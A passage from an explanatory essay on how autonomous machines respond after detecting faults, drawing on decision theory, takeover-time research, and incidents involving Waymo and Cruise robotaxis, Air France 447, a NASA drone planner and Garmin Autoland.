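A loose test can also make a detector look better than it is. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility* tested a new novelty score for learned controllers and found no added benefit from its main idea. In an earlier, looser test, one part of the method had seemed to help about ten times as much as it did in the main test.

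Most of these studies measure whether an alarm is correct, not whether it prevents a failure. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the real robot, the software recorded each alarm without interrupting the robot.

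## Why can a machine notice a problem and still fail?

Information improves an outcome only if it changes a choice, so how much an alarm helps depends on its accuracy and on which actions are still possible when it goes off.

### What a warning is worth

Ronald Howard, an engineer who helped found the field of decision analysis, showed how to put a number on this in *Information Value Theory* (1966). He argued that probabilities alone cannot show how much an uncertainty matters, because that also depends on the consequences. The *value of information* is the expected gain from choosing after a signal arrives instead of before it. In terms of cost:

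value of information = lowest expected cost without the signal − lowest expected cost with it

If the machine would do the same thing whatever the signal, the two costs are equal and the signal is worth nothing.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the road ahead is impassable. Driving into an impassable road carries a penalty of 100, a detour carries a penalty of 1, and driving along a clear road carries none. If driving on is the only option, the average penalty is 10, and even a perfect detector can't reduce it. If the car can take a detour but has no detector, it should always take the detour, for a penalty of 1. A perfect detector lets it take the detour only when necessary, which reduces the average penalty to 0.1.

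Here the detour saves more than the detector does, but that changes if impassable roads are rare:

| Chance that the road is impassable | Options | Average cost without detector | Average cost with perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Drive on | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | Drive on or detour | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | Drive on | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | Drive on or detour | 0.1 | 0.001 |

At 0.1 percent, the detector and the detour together cut the cost to a hundredth, but neither reduces it alone. A car with no detector would never take the detour, and a detector can't change what the car does if there is no detour to take.

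An imperfect detector can be useless even when a detour is available. Suppose again that 10 percent of roads are impassable, and that the detector catches 90 percent of them but raises a false alarm on 5 percent of clear roads. When there is no alarm, the road still has a 1.2 percent chance of being impassable, so driving on carries an average loss of about 1.2. The detour carries a loss of 1, so the car should take it with or without an alarm. A car that drove on whenever there was no alarm would lose about 1.14 on average, which is worse than always taking the detour. If the detector instead caught 99 percent of impassable roads, using it would reduce the average loss by about 0.76.

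### Counting responses

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby approached the problem by counting. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he used *variety* to mean the number of different states something can be in, and derived the *law of requisite variety*. A simple version is:

number of different outcomes ≥ number of different disturbances ÷ number of different responses

Suppose a machine can meet 12 kinds of trouble and has three responses. It must use at least one response for four or more kinds of trouble. If the same response to different troubles always gives different outcomes, that response leads to at least four outcomes, and the designers may want only one. Getting that outcome every time would take 12 responses. Ashby also related regulation to sensing. A machine that can distinguish only two conditions can use only two responses, however many it has.

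The law sets a minimum, but it is a poor guide to how many responses a real machine needs. One response can suit many kinds of trouble, so the law's assumption that each kind needs its own often fails. Braking works for a fallen tree, a stalled truck or a child in the road, and Deep Space 1 needed only one change of thrusters to cope with either of two stuck valves. Having many responses also doesn't help if none of them suits the problem, as when a car has ten ways of slowing down but needs to reverse. Each added response also gives the software another chance to choose badly.

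### Four ways to fail after a detection

A car that has detected water on the road can still fail in four ways:

| Failure | On the flooded road | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable response | The car cannot turn around, and water is rising behind it | A new action, or a route that avoids the road |
| Response wrong for the situation | The car pulls over into a ditch that is deeper than the road | A different choice among the actions it has |
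| Correct response too late | The car brakes hard but slides into the water | Earlier detection or faster action |
| Severity misjudged | The car treats half a meter of water as a puddle | A better estimate of depth |

Earlier sections described real examples. Ingenuity had no good response in midair once its camera ran out of features to track. Ariane 5's computer detected its own error at once and shut down, which was the wrong response because the backup had the same flaw. The X-31's pilot learned about the unheated probe only seconds before the jet went out of control.

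Detecting a problem late can turn one kind of failure into another, because a machine loses its possible responses one at a time. Suppose a car is approaching a flooded stretch of road at 40 miles per hour (18 meters per second). With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 4 meters per second squared, it needs about 49 meters to stop. If the last side street is 200 meters before the water, a car that detects the flood from 250 meters away can turn off or stop. A car that detects it from 100 meters away can only stop, and one that detects it from 30 meters away will enter the water at more than 25 miles per hour, even if it estimates the depth perfectly.

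### The flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi drove into floodwater on a 40-mile-per-hour road in San Antonio, Texas. The water swept it into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it days later, according to Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis over flooded road incident, deploying OTA software fix*. Another Waymo had a flood incident in the city about two weeks earlier.

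Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, states that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." The car had therefore not missed the water, although Electrek took the two incidents as a sign that Waymo's flood detection needed significant improvement.

The filing does not explain why the car kept going. It gives no estimate of the water's depth, and the space for describing the cause is blank. The software may have misjudged the severity by concluding that the water was probably shallow enough. Or it may have lacked a rule to stop for such water on a faster road, where a stationary car risks being hit from behind. The second explanation fits Waymo's description of the defect somewhat better, because Waymo describes a problem with the car's response. On higher-speed roads, a car that detects a flooded lane it might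 not be able to cross may slow down but not stop.

"Potentially" should have been enough to justify stopping. A response is worth its cost whenever:

chance that the road is impassable > cost of the response ÷ cost of driving in

With the figures used earlier, a detour is worthwhile if the chance that the water is dangerous is above 1 percent. Even if stopping is ten times as bad as a detour because of the traffic behind, it is worthwhile above 10 percent. Slowing down gives a car more time to examine the water, but this helps only if the car can still stop or turn away afterward.

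Depth is hard to judge because a car's cameras and lidar can locate the surface of muddy water but not the road underneath. A few extra centimeters of water can greatly reduce the tires' grip. Suppose a watertight car weighs 2,200 kilograms and has an underside of 8.5 square meters, 17 centimeters above the road. Each centimeter of water above the underside supports 85 kilograms, so the car floats when the water is about 43 centimeters deep. At 30 centimeters, the tires carry half of the car's weight and have roughly half their normal grip, so even a moderate current may push the car sideways. Software could estimate depth by comparing the waterline with a stored map of the road's height, but this would fail if the flood had washed part of the road away.

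Outside information about the danger was also available. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area that day, both tagged as a "considerable" threat.

Four days after the incident, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo had already applied an interim remedy on the day of the incident, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. In May, NHTSA listed the final remedy as still under development. The interim restrictions made a car less likely to encounter a flood but did not improve its response if it encountered one.

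This weakness showed during a storm in Atlanta on May 20, when an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that those alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. It did not answer when asked how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict.

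### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

The San Antonio car kept moving when it should have stopped. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped but then started moving again with a woman trapped underneath.

The woman was crossing a street against the signal at about 9:29 p.m. when a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which had no one inside. The driver fled. Cruise (2024) later released a technical analysis that it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. It gives this sequence, with times measured from the Cruise car's impact:

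| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 miles per hour |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the car's motion, triggering its traction control |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and starts to stop the car |
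| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 meters) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise's software had two responses to a collision like this. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but after a side impact, which the software rated as less severe, it was supposed to move to the outermost lane and stop there. The software located the impact using the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. The woman was too close and too low for the relevant lidars to detect anything but one raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car.

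A second error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but Cruise's map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for another place to stop.

The software could have responded cautiously without recognizing the woman, because Cruise had programmed it to treat anything it hit that was not a vehicle or other large object as a possible pedestrian. It applied that rule to this collision, yet it chose to move 0.05 seconds after stopping. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

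Pulling over was a sensible response to many problems but a terrible one in this case. It was a standard way to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) points out that the risk in such a condition need not be minimal, and suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged designers to make cars clear the lane quickly.

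This was partly a failure of perception, because a correct estimate of where the woman was would have led to an emergency stop. But the choice between the two responses should not have depended so heavily on an estimate that the sensors could not make reliably. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as waiting, the car should wait whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds 1 in 10,000. The chance is far higher than that after the car has hit something that may be a pedestrian.

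Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after it detects any collision. Cruise's staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over, so a short wait would have let someone look before it moved. A simpler car that could only make an emergency stop would also have done better, which illustrates the limits of Ashby's law.

The final stop was the right response, but it came late. The software detected that the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, but it did not identify a trapped person. The mismatch put the car into a degraded mode, which Exponent describes as producing an "immediate stop". Koopman notes that this mode slows the car gradually. The car took three seconds to stop, whereas braking at 4 meters per second squared would have stopped it from its top speed in under one second. This check on the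 car's own condition still limited the harm, because without it the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The car also braked late before the impact, although people disagree about how much it could have done. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before the impact would have avoided the collision. Koopman therefore argues that the car was physically able to stop in time. But the woman had only just landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had to respond instantly. The car had a more realistic chance about two seconds earlier, when the Nissan hit her in view of its cameras.

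Exponent concludes in its summary that the Cruise car's collision with the woman might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, unless the reaction took more than two seconds. The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's path, not whether they would hit each other. Exponent also judged that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the Cruise car's collision.

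The car had also accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour in the 2.6 seconds that the woman spent crossing its lane before the Nissan hit her. It sped up because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the way, but the extra speed left less time to react when she came back.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to the description NHTSA quotes, the software could make a car try to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still, and this could happen if the car hit a pedestrian low on the ground in its path.

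### Is stopping enough?

Both cases could be used to argue that a machine doesn't need a wide choice of responses, only the ability to detect trouble and stop. The San Antonio car would have been safe if it had stopped before the water, and the Cruise car would not have dragged anyone if it had stayed where it was.

When a car detects a problem, stopping is often enough. A stationary car cannot run anyone over, can keep collecting data, and can usually wait a long time for help. The car also does not need to know exactly what is wrong before it stops. Stopping is enough when the car can stop before reaching the hazard, stay there safely, and later get either help or a good reason to move again.

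A storm in San Francisco on November 18, 2026, showed both the benefits and the drawbacks of stopping. At about 10:20 a.m., a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). A passenger elsewhere in the city said that another Waymo had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half. Waymo suspended service for the rest of the day. But firefighters also rescued two people stranded in their cars by floodwater that morning, so a blocked lane was far from the worst possible result.

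Even if a car stops whenever it doubts a puddle is safe, it still needs to judge severity, because frequent unnecessary stops delay its passengers and everyone behind it. In early May, a Waymo in Austin stalled because of water on North Lamar Boulevard while human drivers passed through the next lane without difficulty, Traffic Technology Today reports. The Waymo may still have been right to stop, since the water in its lane may have been deeper and it did not need to be certain of danger to justify stopping.

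Stopping also causes more disruption when many cars do it at once. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) mentions a system malfunction in April that left more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stationary in traffic in Wuhan, China. A blackout in San Francisco, which the next section covers, caused similar trouble for Waymo.

Where a car stops can matter as much as whether it stops, because pulling over can take it into the hazard it is trying to avoid. A passenger in Atlanta told AJC that her Waymo first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church parking lot. A car that stops at the edge of a flash flood may also have to move again if the water rises.

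A self-driving car can detect a hazard and correctly stop for it, but its software must then decide when to start again, and it can do so too soon. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove off before the bus had turned off its flashing red lights or pulled in its stop arm.

Aircraft have much less freedom to stop. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. The delivery drone from the first section could hover, but with 45 watt-hours left and motors drawing about 500 watts, its battery would run out in little more than five minutes. Each minute of hovering would also shorten its remaining range by about 600 meters. To stop safely, an aircraft has to land, which requires a suitable site within reach. The crew of Flight 1549 knew at once that they had lost thrust, but by Atkins's calculation, they lost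 their last chance of reaching a runway at LaGuardia about 20 seconds after the engines failed.

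## When does handing the problem to a person work?

When a machine has no good response of its own, its designers often make a person the fallback. An occupant can take the controls, a remote worker can send advice while the machine keeps driving itself, or a remote operator can drive or fly it over a radio link. All three depend on the same condition:

time the machine can stay safe > time to reach a person + time for the person to understand + time for the response to take effect

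What that condition demands is different in each case:

| Form of handover | Time | Attention | Communications | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant takes control | Often only seconds | Awake, and able to drop any other task | An alert that explains the problem | A capable driver or pilot in every vehicle |
| Remote worker advises | The machine can wait somewhere safe | One request at a time | A working link, though a short delay does little harm | Enough workers for the worst hour |
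| Remote operator drives or flies | Fractions of a second for each command | Continuous, on one vehicle | Steady video with very little delay | About one operator per vehicle being driven |

Waymo's remote workers mainly advise its cars. According to Gizmodo, they can point out a closed lane, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it to consider. Waymo (2026) said about 70 agents were on duty in February for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that only a US-based team for crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car.

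Advice can be wrong, so the car has to check it. All seven companies that answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office points to a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that casts doubt on the claim.

Remote driving is far more sensitive to delay. If transmitting video and commands takes half a second in total, a car travels 9 meters in that time at 40 miles per hour and about 1 meter at 5 miles per hour, not counting the operator's reaction time. Remote driving is therefore better suited to moving a stuck car than to avoiding a crash. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that delays vary between companies and that each company seems to decide for itself how much delay is safe.

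### How long does a driver need?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. The studies measured the time from an alert or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean times for the 520 experimental conditions averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest drivers had a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

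Comparisons within the same studies show what makes people slower or faster:

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone* | −1.41 s |

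*Based on five or fewer studies.

The effect of practice is one reason to treat the other figures with caution. An owner whose car seldom needs help may go months between takeovers, so each takeover will be more like a participant's first attempt than their second. Another reason is that only five of the studies used a real car.

Drivers on real roads can appear to respond much faster. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But manufacturers' test drivers are paid to watch the road, which may explain much of the difference.

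People take over faster when they have less time, but they then tend to drive worse, so a short average takeover time in emergencies does not show that a short warning is enough. Martens and Zhang (2020) caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the 129 studies measured how quickly people took over, not how well, and that averages hide the slow individuals, who are the ones likely to crash.

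Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 9 percent of drivers would need more than 5 seconds, 2 percent more than 7, and 1 in 370 more than 10. The 10 seconds that UN Regulation No. 157 normally allows would be too short for some drivers, which is why the car must be able to stop by itself. Warning drivers much earlier would not fully solve the problem, because they could mistake the request for a false alarm and ignore it, according to research cited by Liang and colleagues.

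### Air France 447

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 took over almost instantly, but they did not understand what had gone wrong. On June 1, 2009, their Airbus A330 was cruising at about 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, when ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. The French accident investigator, BEA, reconstructed what followed in its final report (2012):

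| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | One copilot takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
| 11 s | The other says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, and the warning stops although the aircraft is still stalled |
| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the ocean |

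All 228 people aboard died.

The aircraft's computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent. They disconnected the autopilot and switched the flight controls to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The cockpit screen listed these consequences but not their cause. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. At one point the copilot flying the aircraft reduced thrust, and later said he had the impression that they "have speed".

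The pilots also received other misleading signals with the handover. Guidance bars on their displays disappeared and reappeared, sometimes indicating that they should raise the nose. The stall warning depended on the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but the software rejected that angle whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped in the deepest part of the stall, and lowering the nose, the correct response, could set it off again.

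The procedure for the initial problem, unreliable airspeed, called for little more than holding a suitable nose angle and thrust. Every speed display was correct again within about a minute, but by then the copilot's inputs had taken the aircraft outside its flight envelope. Neither copilot had practiced this procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude.

A clear message might not have saved them. Both copilots noticed within seconds that something was wrong with the speeds, but they didn't connect this with the procedure. BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had often failed to apply it too, though without straying as far from their flight paths. A message that named both the fault and the response would still have removed a step that those crews kept missing. BEA lists the lack of a clear display among the factors behind the accident, along with training, teamwork and the crew's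 failure to recognize the stall.

A lower court cleared Airbus and Air France in 2023, but an appeals court convicted both of corporate manslaughter in May 2026. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) predicted that the legal battle would continue. Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". BEA listed a much broader set of causes, but its list was not meant to assign blame.

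### Does it help if the machine reports its own confidence?

A machine can also report how reliable its own judgment is at that moment. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 instructor pilots and a simulated aid for handling ice. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence updated during the flight. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and more often reversed a first response that was not working.

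Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) tested 59 people in a simulated automated car in snow for *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving*. Drivers who were shown how uncertain the car was took over faster when they had to, even though they spent less time watching the road. They also trusted the car less, which was probably sensible in snow.

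Helping people judge when to trust a machine doesn't always improve their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Yunfeng Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict strangers' incomes with help from an AI model. Participants who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was high, but their final accuracy did not improve.

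A small calculation shows how both results are possible. Suppose a machine is right 95 percent of the time when confident and 60 percent when unsure, and each happens half the time. Always following the machine gives the right answer 77.5 percent of the time. A person who is right on 75 percent of the unsure cases can raise that to 85 percent by taking over only those cases. If the person also gets only 60 percent of them right, because the same cases are hard for people too, taking over gains nothing.

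The confidence figure also has to be accurate. If a neural network assigns too much confidence to its reading of an unfamiliar image and the display shows that figure, a person will be less likely to step in.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car first sent a remote worker a request to confirm it was safe to proceed, and waited for an answer.

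Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual number and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, or SFCTA, describes "over 1500 robotaxis" as stalled, but this seems to confuse stops with vehicles. Waymo also says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

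The consequences were still serious. SFCTA reports at least 63 manual retrievals. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. In Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a company representative calls the obstructions of first responders a "small number of instances". At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologized for the disruption but declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic. The 7,000 crossings are good evidence about the driving software, but without that figure they show little about the effect on the streets.

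*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reported that outside experts first suspected the cars had lost their cellular connection. Waymo later attributed the problem to a backlog of requests. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, said the situation was "not an edge case." Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure".

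In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith raises the possibility that the queue of requests was badly managed. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so workers who answered requests in the order they arrived might have helped a car that was still blocked. He also wonders whether the cars might have rejected the workers' advice, which is the opposite of the problem that worries Senator Markey.

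### Why the queue grew

Suppose ten remote workers each take 30 seconds to handle a request from a car, so together they clear 20 a minute. A blackout raises the number of requests to 40 a minute. The queue grows by 20 cars a minute, and after 15 minutes 300 cars are waiting. The next car to join will wait 15 minutes. Bringing in ten more workers then would only stop the queue from growing. If requests instead fell to 10 a minute, the original ten workers would still need half an hour to clear the queue.

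A real queue would eventually grow more slowly, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests, but by then much of the fleet would be stopped in the road.

Ten workers are usually enough when cars need help for unrelated reasons. If each of 1,000 cars needs help about once every 100 minutes, an average of 10 requests arrive each minute. More than 20 arrive in only about one minute out of 600, and the workers soon catch up. In a blackout, many cars need help for the same reason. Each car now needs help every 25 minutes, which alone produces the 40 requests a minute. The staffing plan fails for the same reason as three altimeters with the same software bug, because both work only if problems occur independently.

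Hiring enough people to handle the blackout would take 20 workers, who would be busy a quarter of the time on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper than hiring them. Waymo told the commission that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there have more context and need fewer confirmations. In the invented example, an alert after two minutes would come when 40 cars were waiting instead of 300.

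These changes address the cause Waymo identified, but they apply only to dark traffic lights. An earthquake could damage the phone network while also producing thousands of requests about rubble or closed bridges.

### When is a person a sound fallback?

Handing the problem to a person works when the machine can stay safe while it waits and has something safe to do if no answer comes. Ingenuity's engineers could spend days on a failed sensor because the helicopter was sitting on the ground. A robotaxi parked at the curb can wait for advice about a confusing row of cones. A car that can stop by itself does not need every driver to take over quickly.

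Waiting in a live traffic lane is harder to defend. According to Smith, a car that pauses there in a way a human driver would not arguably belongs in Level 3 of the standard scale of driving automation, not Level 4. Level 3 relies on a person as the fallback, while a Level 4 system has to provide its own. On that view, remote helpers in San Francisco had been doing a job that the cars were supposed to do alone.

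Handover is a poor fallback when the machine must act within a second or two, or when the event that causes the problem also cuts the link to the person or overwhelms the staff. A drone whose radio fails along with its GPS cannot count on a remote pilot. Koopman wants Waymo to hold disaster drills and invite city officials, which would test the cars, the phone network and the people answering requests together.

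## What can a machine change once it knows?

A machine that cannot wait for a person has to change something itself. It can change its goal, its route, which sensors it relies on, how it divides work among its motors or control surfaces, its control law, or its learned behavior.

Designers can script such changes in advance or give the machine the means to work them out. Bajwa's *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* ranks spacecraft from level 0 (remote control) to level 10 (a fleet that runs itself), and puts the boundary between these two approaches between levels 3 and 4. At level 3, "scripted response to failures", a spacecraft diagnoses its own health and, if it cannot carry on, goes into safe mode, a preset state in which it waits for instructions from Earth. At level 4, "fault-adaptive vehicle", it compensates for failures in its controls, plans its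 own trajectory and manages its own resources.

The boundary is not sharp, because Bajwa already allows some adaptive control at level 3. *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications*, by Frost, Goebel and Celaya, draws a similar distinction between automatic systems, which carry out their plans exactly as programmed, and autonomous ones, which can decide to act without outside influence.

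Scripts are easier to test, and Bajwa points out that very unlikely or minor failures may need no automatic response. But a script covers only what its writers expected. A month after the Cassini probe left for Saturn, its propellant tanks were first pressurized and a regulator leaked badly. Engineers on Earth had to redesign the probe's fault protection.

### Changing the goal

A machine that can no longer do its whole job may still be able to do part of it and pass the rest to another machine. In *Integrating Self-Health Awareness in Autonomous Systems*, Reichard (2002) simulated two underwater vehicles searching an area together. Software on one vehicle detected that the vehicle's power system was losing capacity and sent a message to the other vehicle, which took over more of the area.

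Suppose two vehicles each have enough energy to search for ten hours and a share of the area that takes eight. If one vehicle's energy falls to five hours, the other can take on two of the three hours of work it can't finish, leaving one hour's worth of the area unsearched. The software then has to choose which part to leave out, based on how much energy remains, regardless of why the rest was lost.

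The vehicles can coordinate over a poor radio or sonar link because they exchange conclusions rather than raw data. Reichard estimates that processing the data on board reduces hundreds of kilobytes of sensor readings to tens of bytes. The vehicles could report to a single supervisor, but the team would then depend on the supervisor's survival. If every vehicle shares its condition with all the others, another vehicle can take over as supervisor.

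### Changing the route

Schumann and colleagues built the Decision Maker, a NASA program that turns a diagnosis into a new flight plan. It runs every two seconds. Engineers give it a model that links each failure to restrictions on how the aircraft may fly. For example, a weak battery rules out steep climbs. If the lidar altimeter fails, the aircraft may have to stay at least 30 feet above the ground because its other altimeters are less precise.

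The Decision Maker then tries possible actions in order, starting with those that disturb the mission least:

1. Follow the existing plan to the next waypoint.
2. Perform a maneuver that helps to diagnose the fault.
3. Reconfigure the aircraft, for example by switching to another battery or sensor.
4. Skip a waypoint.
5. Divert to an emergency landing site.
6. Land at the nearest safe point.
7. Open a parachute.

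For each action, the software predicts the aircraft's resulting position and battery charge and checks them against the restrictions. If the action is safe, the software plans the next leg from there. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries the next action on the list.

Take the delivery drone from the first section, which is four kilometers from base with 45 watt-hours left. A planner of this kind might work through its options like this:

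| Action | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fly home as planned | Needs 56 watt-hours | Rejected |
| Switch off a 20-watt camera, then fly home | Needs 53 watt-hours | Rejected |
| Skip a waypoint | The route is already direct | Not available |
| Divert to a landing pad two kilometers away | Needs 28 watt-hours | Accepted |

The search stops there, so the drone never considers its parachute.

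NASA tested the Decision Maker on an eight-rotor drone at its Ames Research Center in California. The drone was surveying a field from about 4 meters up. After about two minutes, the ground station made the simulated lidar altimeter fail. The altitude readings disagreed, but the software could not determine whether the lidar, the barometric altimeter or GPS was at fault. The Decision Maker commanded the drone to climb 4 meters. The lidar reading stayed constant during the climb, which identified it as the faulty sensor.

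The survey needed a working lidar and the drone had no spare, so it could not complete the survey by continuing, reconfiguring or taking a shortcut. There were three possible landing sites. The first was behind a fence that the drone could not safely cross without its lidar, and every route to the second went through airspace reserved for other drones. The software found a clear route to the third, and the drone flew there.

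This was one flight with one planted fault, and Schumann and colleagues say it did not use most of the program's advanced features. A safety pilot also handled takeoff and the final landing. Still, every step worked, from detecting a disagreement between sensors to producing a route that accounted for both the fault and the other aircraft.

The planner's battery forecast is a weaker point because its simple model gives a single figure, with no allowance for error. In the example above, a pad that needed 44 of the 45 watt-hours would also have passed, although a slight headwind could have brought the drone down short of it. A safe version would need a margin based on the spread of prediction errors, as described in the section on batteries.

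### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

Garmin's Autoland can take over a small aircraft in flight and land it without a pilot. It was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, in a Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers. The aircraft was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when its cabin lost pressure.

Autoland engaged even though the pilots had put on oxygen masks and were never incapacitated. According to The Air Current, it can start automatically after sustained use of another Garmin feature, which begins a descent when cabin pressure is abnormally low, and this is apparently what happened. The trigger was therefore cabin pressure, which is only indirect evidence of the pilots' condition. Autoland still broadcast "pilot incapacitation" over the radio.

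Autoland then selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and worked out a route. The system considers runway size, wind and precipitation when choosing an airport. Thurber reports in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* that it announced a runway and predicted a landing in 19 minutes. The system also lowers the flaps and landing gear, brakes the aircraft to a stop and shuts down the engines. The aircraft landed successfully and flew out the next day.

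The pilots could have taken over but chose to leave Autoland on. Their company, in a statement quoted by FlightGlobal, cited cloud, mountains, icing, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the system. Because of this design, the pilots could not change radio frequency without canceling Autoland, so they could not handle the radio themselves and keep the automatic flying. The FAA said the pilot lost communication with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland in 1st emergency use* (2025).

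The false inference did no harm because the response also suited the real situation. It might have mattered more if something had gone wrong late in the approach. Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again, and the flight manual supplement does not tell pilots this. Garmin and the FAA accepted lower reliability than airliners' automatic landing systems must have, reasoning that without a working pilot the flight would probably end badly anyway. That reasoning is weaker when two capable pilots are aboard.

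Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reported in October that this was still the only recorded emergency activation. One success is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that worked only half the time would have an even chance of succeeding once. Most of the evidence for Autoland comes from Garmin's own flight testing.

### Changing the sensors or sharing out the work

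Switching to another sensor can take a fraction of a second, but the software must first identify the faulty sensor and have a substitute that does not share the fault. Ingenuity's engineers replaced a failed inclinometer with an estimate from other motion sensors, and a drone that loses GPS may be able to navigate by camera.

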